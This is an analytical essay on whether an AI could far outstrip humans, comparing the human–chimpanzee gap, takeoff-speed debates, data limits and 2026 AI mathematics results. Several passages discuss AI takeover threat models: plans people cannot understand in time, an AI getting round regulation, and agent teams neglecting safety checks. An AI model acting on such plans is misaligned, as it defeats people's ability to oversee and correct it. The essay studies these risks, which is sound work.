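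The objection to rankings doesn't apply when one mind is better at everything, because the ranking is then the same however abilities are weighted. The weights also matter little when one mind is better at nearly everything. Chimpanzees climb better than adult humans, but hardly any sensible set of weights would rank them higher in today's world. Superintelligence, as people usually define it, would have a similar lead over us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a mixture of strengths and weaknesses is much more likely, but they don't show that such a broad lead is impossible.

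Their view even gives some support to the argument's conclusion. A change to a photograph that no person would notice can make an image-recognition program mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments published in 2019 by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that such programs respond consistently to patterns in the image that people can't see, so the mistake may be less stupid than it looks. The programs use information that we miss, though they are not above us on any general scale. An AI might therefore do things we don't understand because it is strange, even if the gap between us is not like the one between humans and chimpanzees.

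### Steps that can happen only once

The third premise depends on what kind of difference separates humans from chimpanzees. A *threshold difference* is a difference between having an ability and lacking it, such as between someone who can swim and someone who can't. The difference between a fast swimmer and a slow one is only a difference of degree. Vinding argues that two threshold differences separate people today from chimpanzees, and that neither can occur again.

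Symbolic language allowed people to go from no physics to a physics that predicts where the planets will be. A more intelligent mind could make those predictions slightly more accurate, but Vinding thinks no such improvement could match the original step. Similarly, people can discover only once that species evolve.

The other difference between humans and chimpanzees is technology that builds on earlier technology. A chimpanzee uses the energy in its food, while people together use hundreds of quintillions of joules a year from other sources. An AI might use more energy and store more knowledge, but people already increase both every year without becoming a new species.

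According to Vinding, both steps took place mostly between early humans and people today, through culture. He therefore doubts that improving one machine's "brain" would suddenly put it as far ahead of us as we are ahead of chimpanzees.

Other apes have a little of what sets humans apart, however. Apes in human homes have learned symbols, and chimpanzees pass on a few techniques. If people got where they are partly by having more of these abilities, then having still more might matter as well. Thresholds are also much easier to identify afterwards. Someone who watched our ancestors two million years ago and noticed that they communicated a little better than other apes would have had no obvious reason to expect their descendants to develop physics.

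Vinding may also underrate what small improvements in accuracy can lead to. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that most of the great principles of physics were probably settled, and that future discoveries would be in the sixth decimal place. Relativity and quantum mechanics followed within about thirty years, and the atomic bomb within about fifty. The new theories hardly changed predictions of where the planets would be, which is Vinding's point, but they gave people abilities that nobody had in 1894.

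### Understanding minds above our own

Vinding quotes two writers who think people could understand much more capable minds. One is Robin Hanson, the source of Vinding's point that goldfish can't think abstractly. Hanson adds that people have developed computer science, neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour, and he thinks these are enough to understand a good deal about many kinds of mind, including some far more capable than ours.

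The writer Ramez Naam considers the extreme case of a Matrioshka brain, an imaginary computer built around an entire star. Physics would limit how much it could compute, and messages between two of these brains would take years because nothing travels faster than light. Its resources would also be finite, so Naam expects different patterns of information inside the brain to compete, evolve and produce parasites. He thinks we could understand the world ten million years from now far better than people without symbolic reasoning could have understood ours.

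Hanson and Naam make a good case that we are not in the position of goldfish. But they are discussing the general nature of a mind, while the argument's conclusion is about what that mind might do. We could understand the first without foreseeing the second, just as an economist may know exactly why supermarkets cut their prices without knowing that one is about to open across the road.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand whatever any mind can explain. An AI might think faster or remember more, but people can add to their speed and memory with computers. If Deutsch is right, nothing could ever surpass us in understanding the way we surpass chimpanzees.

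Deutsch thinks that human explanation made a jump like the one from Roman numerals to the ten digits we use today. Roman numerals need new symbols as the numbers get larger, but the ten digits can express any whole number, so no better system could express more of them.

The comparison also suggests a reason for doubt, because the ten digits can express every whole number but can't express a half until someone adds a decimal point or a fraction bar. A system can be universal for one purpose and still lack something its users haven't thought of. Similarly, people might be able to understand every kind of explanation they know about without being able to tell whether there are other kinds.

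Deutsch may still be right. Specialists could follow the AI proofs they have studied closely so far, which is some evidence for his view. But the AI systems that produced those proofs had learned from human mathematics, and proofs from a system that had developed its own mathematics might be harder to follow.

### In principle and in time

Even if people could understand anything in principle, they might not do so in time for it to matter. For example, anyone who knows the rules of chess could in principle play perfectly by working back from every possible ending. But there are roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, so a computer that evaluated a billion of them every second would need about 10²⁸ years, which is about 10¹⁸ times the age of the universe.

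A difference in speed can also act like a threshold. During the First World War, Lewis Fry Richardson tried to forecast the weather by calculation. He spent about six weeks working out by hand how the weather over part of Europe should have changed in six hours, and got it badly wrong. Even a correct answer would have come weeks too late to be a forecast. In 1950 a team used ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to calculate the next day's weather in about 24 hours, just fast enough to keep pace. Later computers did the same sort of arithmetic as Richardson in minutes, which gave people calculated forecasts in time to use them.

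The ability to make copies might have a similar effect. One brilliant surgeon lets a hospital treat a few more patients, but a million copies of her would give a country a different kind of health service.

Crossing these thresholds changes what a mind can do, but it doesn't make the mind's thinking permanently impossible for others to understand. Richardson could have checked any line of ENIAC's arithmetic. This matters for the third premise because people can do things that chimpanzees can't, and chimpanzees also can't understand how people do them. A faster mind might do things that people can't, but in ways that people could still understand.

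But in a conflict, a plan that people would need ten years to understand might work just as well against them as one they could never understand.

### Thresholds that nobody can name

There may also be thresholds above us that have nothing to do with speed. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* says there might be a divide between humans and AI like the one between humans and other animals, but calls this an open question and finds no good reason to be, say, 90% sure of it.

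Contributors to the discussion disagree about what the next divide could be. One proposes potential immortality and the ability to copy oneself, and compares an AI with these traits to a vampire with loyal servants. Another thinks there isn't another divide, because a species either accumulates culture or doesn't, and an AI could only accumulate it faster. A third says we don't know where the next divide is.

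Nobody can describe another threshold like language, but chimpanzees could not have described language before it existed. If people would be unable to describe the next threshold whether or not there is one, their inability is no evidence either way.

However, people are better placed than chimpanzees to make such a list because they can think about abilities they don't have, such as a bat's echolocation or an imaginary ability to pass a memory directly from one head to another. So the lack of a convincing candidate is weak evidence against another threshold.

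The lack of another threshold might not be very reassuring. In the Slate Star Codex essay, Alexander compares intelligence with the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easier to make bigger by adding fuel. A bomb ten times as powerful is the same kind of weapon, but it could harm people forty kilometres from the target who would have been safe from the smaller one.

### One example

It is hard to judge whether a gap like this can occur again, because humans and chimpanzees are the only known example. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects to drawing conclusions from "a sample size of 1".

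One example is weak evidence about whether a gap like the one between humans and chimpanzees can occur again, because the estimate depends on what we count as a trial. Laplace's rule, which Yudkowsky used for coin tosses, estimates the chance of success on the next trial as the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of trials plus two. Here a success is an increase in intelligence that produces such a gap. If we count only the step from apes to humans, there has been one success in one trial, and the chance is 2/3, or 67%. If we add three earlier increases that produced no such gap, the chance falls to 2/6, or 33%. If we count a hundred species that became more intelligent than their ancestors, only one of which succeeded, it is 2/102, or about 2%.

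A single example also makes it hard to separate causes. Humans differ from chimpanzees in their hands, vocal control and length of childhood as well as their brains. One contributor to the discussion wonders how much of the gap was due to luck, geography or climate. Another points out that elephants and killer whales pass on some culture but may not have had the right bodies to discover fire or farming. If hands were essential, intelligence explains only part of the gap, and a more intelligent AI might gain less from its intelligence unless people gave it robots.

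The gap between humans and chimpanzees proves that an animal can be this far ahead of its close relatives. It also shows that such a gap doesn't require an enormous change in the brain, since ours has only two to four times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's. But one example isn't enough to estimate how likely the next large increase in intelligence is to produce a similar gap.

### What the conclusion needs

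The first premise can hold without a ranking of all minds, as long as an AI can far outdo people at the tasks a plan requires, even if it is hopeless at others. But real-world plans usually require many tasks. An AI that could design a new virus but couldn't order the equipment, notice a failed experiment or tell good work from bad might never carry out its plan. Winning a medal in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that an AI could carry out such a plan.

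The second premise requires room for improvement over the best humans at those same tasks. Noughts and crosses has none, chess has some and arithmetic has an enormous amount. For a task such as negotiating a treaty, nobody knows how well the best possible mind would do, and there is no equivalent of an Elo rating to measure performance.

The third premise is the most demanding. The conclusion holds in full only if an AI could make plans that people could not tell from plans that would fail, even with the best possible teaching and unlimited time. Deutsch's view rules this out, while Vinding's makes it unlikely. The human lead over chimpanzees doesn't refute either writer, because both accept that it exists and dispute only whether anything could have a similar lead over us.

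A weaker conclusion is that an AI could do things that people could not understand *before they had to respond*. This would be true even if the AI were not a different kind of mind, as long as it produced plans faster than people could study them, as AI already does with proofs in some areas of mathematics.

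## How an AI's situation differs from that of the lone human

The engineer who walked into the forest had a modern education, but she had to find her own food, and nobody could help her build anything. Readers who picture her may conclude that a highly capable mind is fairly harmless among less capable ones. An AI among people would have several advantages over her, though it would also lack some things she has.

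### The engineer and the AI compared

| | The engineer among chimpanzees | An AI among people | Effect on the AI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited knowledge | What one person can remember | Much of what people have written | Much stronger |
| Lifespan | A few decades | No natural end, but often a poor memory for recent work | Stronger in the long run |
| Copying | Impossible | As many copies as the computers can run | Much stronger |
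| Speed | Ordinary | Very fast at reading, writing and calculation | Stronger, except when it has to wait for results |
| Communication | Nobody to talk to | Copies can exchange whole books in moments | Stronger |
| Body | Two good hands | None of its own | Weaker |
| Dependence on others | Little, once she can feed herself | Needs people to supply power and chips | Weaker for now |

An AI has far more knowledge than the lone human. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 2.6 billion words in sixty years. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. Reading that much would take the same person more than 4,000 lifetimes.

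The engineer's skills die with her, while a company can store a trained model for as long as it likes. But artificial networks usually learn in one phase and work in another, as *Limits to Learning*, an essay on AI and culture, points out. The engineer remembers which berries made her ill the day before, whereas an AI agent may repeat the previous day's mistake unless it kept a note.

A second engineer would take another twenty-odd years to raise and educate, whereas a company that has trained one model can run thousands of copies. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) mentions swarms of 10,000 agents in OpenAI's earlier work on mathematics. Copies are less useful than separate engineers for catching errors, because they can make the same mistakes. If three engineers each answer a question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will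 be right 89.6% of the time. Three equally accurate copies that always make the same mistakes will be right only 80% of the time.

Speed helps most when the work is all thinking. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases, in 88 hours.

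Communication matters more as the number of copies grows. Reading a million words aloud takes a person about 111 hours, while one computer can send them to another in less than a second.

The engineer has the advantage in the last two rows. She can pick up a stick, whereas an AI needs a robot or a willing person to do it. Chimpanzees also can't cut off her food supply, but people can cut off an AI's electricity. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as fifty million human brains, and people run the power stations. This protection could weaken over time if hospitals and banks came to rely on an AI, because people would then harm themselves by switching it off, whereas chimpanzees lose nothing if the engineer leaves.

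### A cultural shift that AI won't repeat

An AI that starts with human knowledge is far ahead of an untaught human, but it can't repeat the human rise from almost no knowledge to modern science, because it begins with the results. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed what follows from this with Yudkowsky in an online conversation in late 2021. Ngo had once found it fairly convincing that AI would improve very suddenly because humans had done so, at least by the standards of evolution. After studying the details, he concluded that a sharp cultural shift had caused part of the human rise, and that no such shift would occur when people trained AIs.

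In the invented scores from earlier, culture raised the human brain's score from 5 to 1,000. An AI that has learned from human writing already has most of that benefit, so another rise as steep would need a different cause.

Yudkowsky replied that AIs would have advantages that humans never had. He wrote that human brains "don't scale and mesh", meaning that nobody could make Einstein's brain ten times larger or join it to someone else's. Developers might be able to run more and more of an AI. Ngo objected that it was quite difficult at the time to make a trained neural network use extra computing power. Yudkowsky expected developers to invent designs that could use it.

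Yudkowsky was right about scaling, since models now spend hours reasoning about a single problem. It is less clear that they mesh, because AI agents that work together mostly send one another text, as human colleagues do, though much faster.

Another reply to Ngo is that the limits on how people share knowledge are mostly biological. People sleep, forget, become less flexible with age and die, so every generation spends decades learning what the last one knew. Nobody can learn more than a small part of what is known, so people specialise and must explain their specialities to one another. An AI has few of these limits, and a single system might be able to do what takes people a whole civilisation.

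This is a good reason to expect AI to accumulate knowledge faster than people, but AI would not be the first to accumulate it. An AI that made discoveries 10% faster than human scientists would be a valuable colleague whose results everyone could use. If it made them a thousand times faster, people would soon fall behind, and its knowledge would in effect become a separate culture. The biological limits suggest that the second case is possible, but do not show that it is likely.

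Ngo gave another reason to expect a smoother rise. People will do the things that AIs are still bad at. He also thought culture had made such a sharp difference to our ancestors partly because they had no other intelligent species to learn from, whereas AIs can learn from humans. With such a species to learn from, he thought, humans would have developed more gradually.

Yudkowsky accepted that early AI would mostly add one new ability at a time to industries run by people, but he expected this to end once an AI was powerful enough to bypass the human economy. He also argued that if human history contained a threshold, AI's history would probably contain some too, and that AI's history looks simple only because most of it hasn't happened yet. This is a sensible warning against assuming progress will be smooth, but we can't infer from it how large the next threshold will be or when AI will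 reach it.

Both men drew on an event that nobody understands well. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* warns that a trait that makes people today unusual may not have caused the human rise. Children, for example, are exceptionally good at absorbing knowledge. But humans have evolved alongside culture for about ten thousand generations, so this talent may be largely a result of culture rather than the reason it began. If so, we can't tell from people today which ability an AI would need for a similar rise.

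### What evolution selected for

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also questioned the comparison with apes in his 2018 blog post "Takeoff speeds", about the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He argued that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or culture, so it is no surprise that they are bad at them. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness from the start. According to *Changing selection pressures argument*, a short encyclopedia entry titled after Ngo's 2020 name for the argument, this is a reason to expect AI to improve continuously rather than in one great jump.

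Suppose, for example, that a village breeds dogs for herding sheep for a century and then starts breeding them to pull sledges. A graph of their pulling strength would be nearly flat for a hundred years and then rise steeply. The rise would come from the change in what the breeders were selecting for, but someone who saw only the graph might think that dogs suddenly become strong once they reach a certain size. If the breeders had wanted sledge dogs all along, the graph would have risen steadily.

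A comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them better at accumulating culture* argues that AI developers have foresight that evolution lacks. Evolution favours whatever helps an animal reproduce now. A chimpanzee with an unusual talent for learning from others gains little if the others know nothing worth learning, and the larger brain required for that talent uses energy every day. Evolution could therefore miss a small change that would have led to an advanced culture many generations later. An AI developer who wanted such a culture could make that change deliberately.

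Christiano expected AI to transform the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful. He forecast that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now.

In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered the post point by point. Yudkowsky and Christiano's record of that answer and the conversation that followed contains three main replies.

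His first reply concerned the range of what humans can do. Natural selection favoured people who could make stone axes and outwit their neighbours, yet the same brains can also build nuclear power stations. Evolution doesn't add many genes at once, so a fairly small change to an ape's brain must have been enough to produce this range of abilities. Christiano's argument explains why evolution had not been selecting for the change, but not why the change had such wide effects.

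Yudkowsky also denied that an almost finished invention usually has almost its full effect. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but nowhere near 10% of our effect on the world. He compared this with a nuclear reactor, where a small change in the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces can make a large difference. If that number is 0.999, one neutron leads to an average of 0.00005 neutrons after 10,000 rounds. If it is 1.001, the average is about 22,000. An AI that can improve itself might cross a similar threshold.

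The third reply was that AI developers could scale up hardware in ways evolution could not. Once they have a working artificial brain, they might make it a hundred times larger by adding a hundred times as many chips, and run some of its thoughts ten thousand times faster.

The reactor is a good counterexample to the idea that small changes always have small effects. It doesn't show that AI is like a reactor, since many processes that feed on themselves also slow down. For example, a company can reinvest its profits every year and still run out of customers. Yudkowsky's point about generality is stronger because it rests on something that happened. But it shows only that a small change can have a large effect, which Christiano can accept. They disagree about whether developers looking for useful changes will find the most valuable ones early, and so gain from them gradually, or come across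 one of them late.

Events since then partly support both Christiano and Yudkowsky. AI became useful to programmers, translators and students long before it could match people at everything, as Christiano's argument suggests, whereas companies never employed chimpanzees in office work. But the world economy is not close to doubling in four years, as Yudkowsky expected. He thought regulation and slow-moving institutions would limit AI's economic effects until an AI could get round them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has its effects, but they don't share his view that AI will suddenly escape this limit.

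### Can an AI outgrow the culture it learned from?

If AI starts with human knowledge, it might also be stuck there. *Limits to Learning* makes this argument in roughly four steps:

1. People learn nearly everything they can do by copying others, because most new ideas fail when somebody tries them.
2. A culture advances when many people try different things and the next generation copies what worked.
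3. No individual can gather enough experience alone to get far beyond the surrounding culture, however intelligent that person is.
4. An AI also learns from data, so it will face the same limit.

To illustrate the third step, the essay asks whether readers would rather have an IQ of 200 or immediate access to every research paper from the next fifty years. Most scientists would surely take the papers. The essay then raises the IQ to 400 and asks at what IQ the two offers would be equally attractive.

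Some of the essay's claims about animals go too far. It calls the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees "small to none", and supposes that a cat's brain could be as good a language model as GPT-4 if someone could set its connections directly. But the chimpanzee Gua was raised almost the same way as Donald Kellogg and never said a word. The argument about data could still be right even if the essay is wrong about apes.

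The essay supports it with *scaling laws*, which are formulas that predict how well a language model will do from its size and the amount of text it learns from. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published one of the best known in 2022. For a model with N adjustable numbers that trains on D tokens, it gives the average error in predicting the next token as

1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

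For a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second term is about 0.08 and the third about 0.16. Making the model infinitely large would remove only the 0.08. Reducing the 0.16 requires more text, and ten times as much would roughly halve it. On this measure, a bigger "brain" runs into a limit if the data stays the same.

But the formula measures how well a model predicts text, not how much it can work out. Predicting the result of every experiment in a scientific paper would take more knowledge than the scientists had when they began. Developers also no longer rely on imitation alone. They let models attempt problems and reward the successful attempts, which gives the models data that no person wrote.

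An AI that knew only what humans already know could still make discoveries by combining that knowledge. Suppose mathematics has 1,000 techniques, divided into 20 fields of 50, and each mathematician knows all the techniques in one field. Each field has 1,225 possible pairs of techniques, so between them the mathematicians can try 24,500 pairs. There are 499,500 pairs in total, so for more than 95% of them, no single person knows both techniques. Real mathematicians collaborate and read outside their fields, so the true figure must be lower. But an AI that knew every technique could try all the pairs without any new data.

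Something like this seems to have happened. The mathematician Roman Sauer had several times used an unusual trick that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes finding the trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* reports that many of the company's other new proofs also combined ideas from distant fields and drew on more knowledge than one person could have.

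### Thirty-two problems in six months

OpenAI published those solutions on 6 October 2026, in 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech and colleagues report that the model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. On average, each result took about three hours of the computing available to ChatGPT Pro subscribers. One paper proved much of what the Riemann hypothesis implies about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude.

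djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tried to measure the whole wave of results by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved within six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together. The previous record for a single year was four, so the new rate was sixteen times the old record.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of those that people had produced over the previous decade. So AI was not mainly finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement because a computer can search through many candidates.

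The count refutes the strongest form of the data-limit argument. In mathematics, AI has gone well beyond the culture it learned from, but its results still build on that culture. Alpöge calls the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a descendant of an argument by Stepanov that settled a related problem. Leech and colleagues note that the October paper on prime numbers describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

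Building on earlier work doesn't make the results less original, since human mathematicians do the same. But it means the lone human is a poor guide to AI. The engineer in the forest might be as clever as Alpöge, but she could build on Stepanov's work only if she happened to remember it.

### Why proofs are a favourable case

*Limits to Learning* has a partial defence, because it already allows one exception. It accepts that AlphaGo Zero quickly surpassed human players, but attributes this to self-play, which gave the program almost unlimited data. Mathematics is similar in one respect, since a computer can check a formal proof without human help.

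A reliable checker is useful even after training. Suppose a model solves a problem in only one of every thousand attempts. If it makes 3,000 attempts, there is a 95% chance that at least one is right, and the checker will find it. Now suppose the checker also accepts 1% of the wrong attempts. It will accept about three right answers and thirty wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only a 9% chance of being right. There isn't even a checker that good for questions such as which of 3,000 plans would best improve a school.

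A failed attempt at a mathematics problem also uses up only some computing time. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them, fewer than one in ten. That is still an impressive record in mathematics, but a surgeon who succeeded in one operation out of ten would soon lose her job. The essay makes the same objection to stories in which an AI takes over the world on its first attempt. Such a plan would probably need practice, and people might notice the failures.

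Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, we can't infer from the 32 problems that AI is about to outdo people at diplomacy or management. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* places the sciences on a similar scale, with pure mathematics and theoretical computer science at one end because they rely on deduction, and physics further along because it depends on experiments. An OpenAI researcher recently used 400 million tokens trying to get a realistic quantum theory of gravity from AI, without success.

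Progress on testable tasks may still be enough to improve AI at other tasks. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Yudkowsky, who writes that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He includes improving AI itself, because developers can measure whether a new model outperforms an old one. But they can measure this most easily on tasks with clear answers, so a model that gets better at designing models that pass tests might widen the gap between those tasks and others before closing it.

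### Do AIs have a culture of their own?

A group of AI agents has both the inherited knowledge that the fifty infants among chimpanzees lacked and the company that the engineer lacked. The agents also have cumulative culture if they pass on what they have learned and build on it.

In mathematics, AIs have begun to build on one another's results. One of OpenAI's October papers concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any procedure can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that the paper's proof depends on two other new results from the same release. Four more papers in the release cite the result on prime numbers. People chose the problems and ran the model, but no person had to understand one AI result before the model used it in another.

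A culture can pass on mistakes as well as discoveries. Leech and colleagues report that within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and another 14 had needed repairs. If a model builds on a faulty result, its next proof will be faulty too. A formal check can catch such errors in mathematics, but agents that shared advice about running a company would have no such check.

Having company can also make people less likely to act when something goes wrong. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. A group of AI agents might have the same weakness if each treated safety as somebody else's task.

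Adding agents can make a team less safe. In a hypothetical example, an agent working alone checks for a certain danger 90% of the time and misses it the other 10%. If five agents each check only 30% of the time because they expect the others to do so, the chance that nobody checks is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

Human organisations often appoint a safety officer so that someone is clearly responsible for safety, and a team of AI agents could do the same. But if the AI safety officer is a copy of the agents it supervises, it may overlook the same dangers they do.
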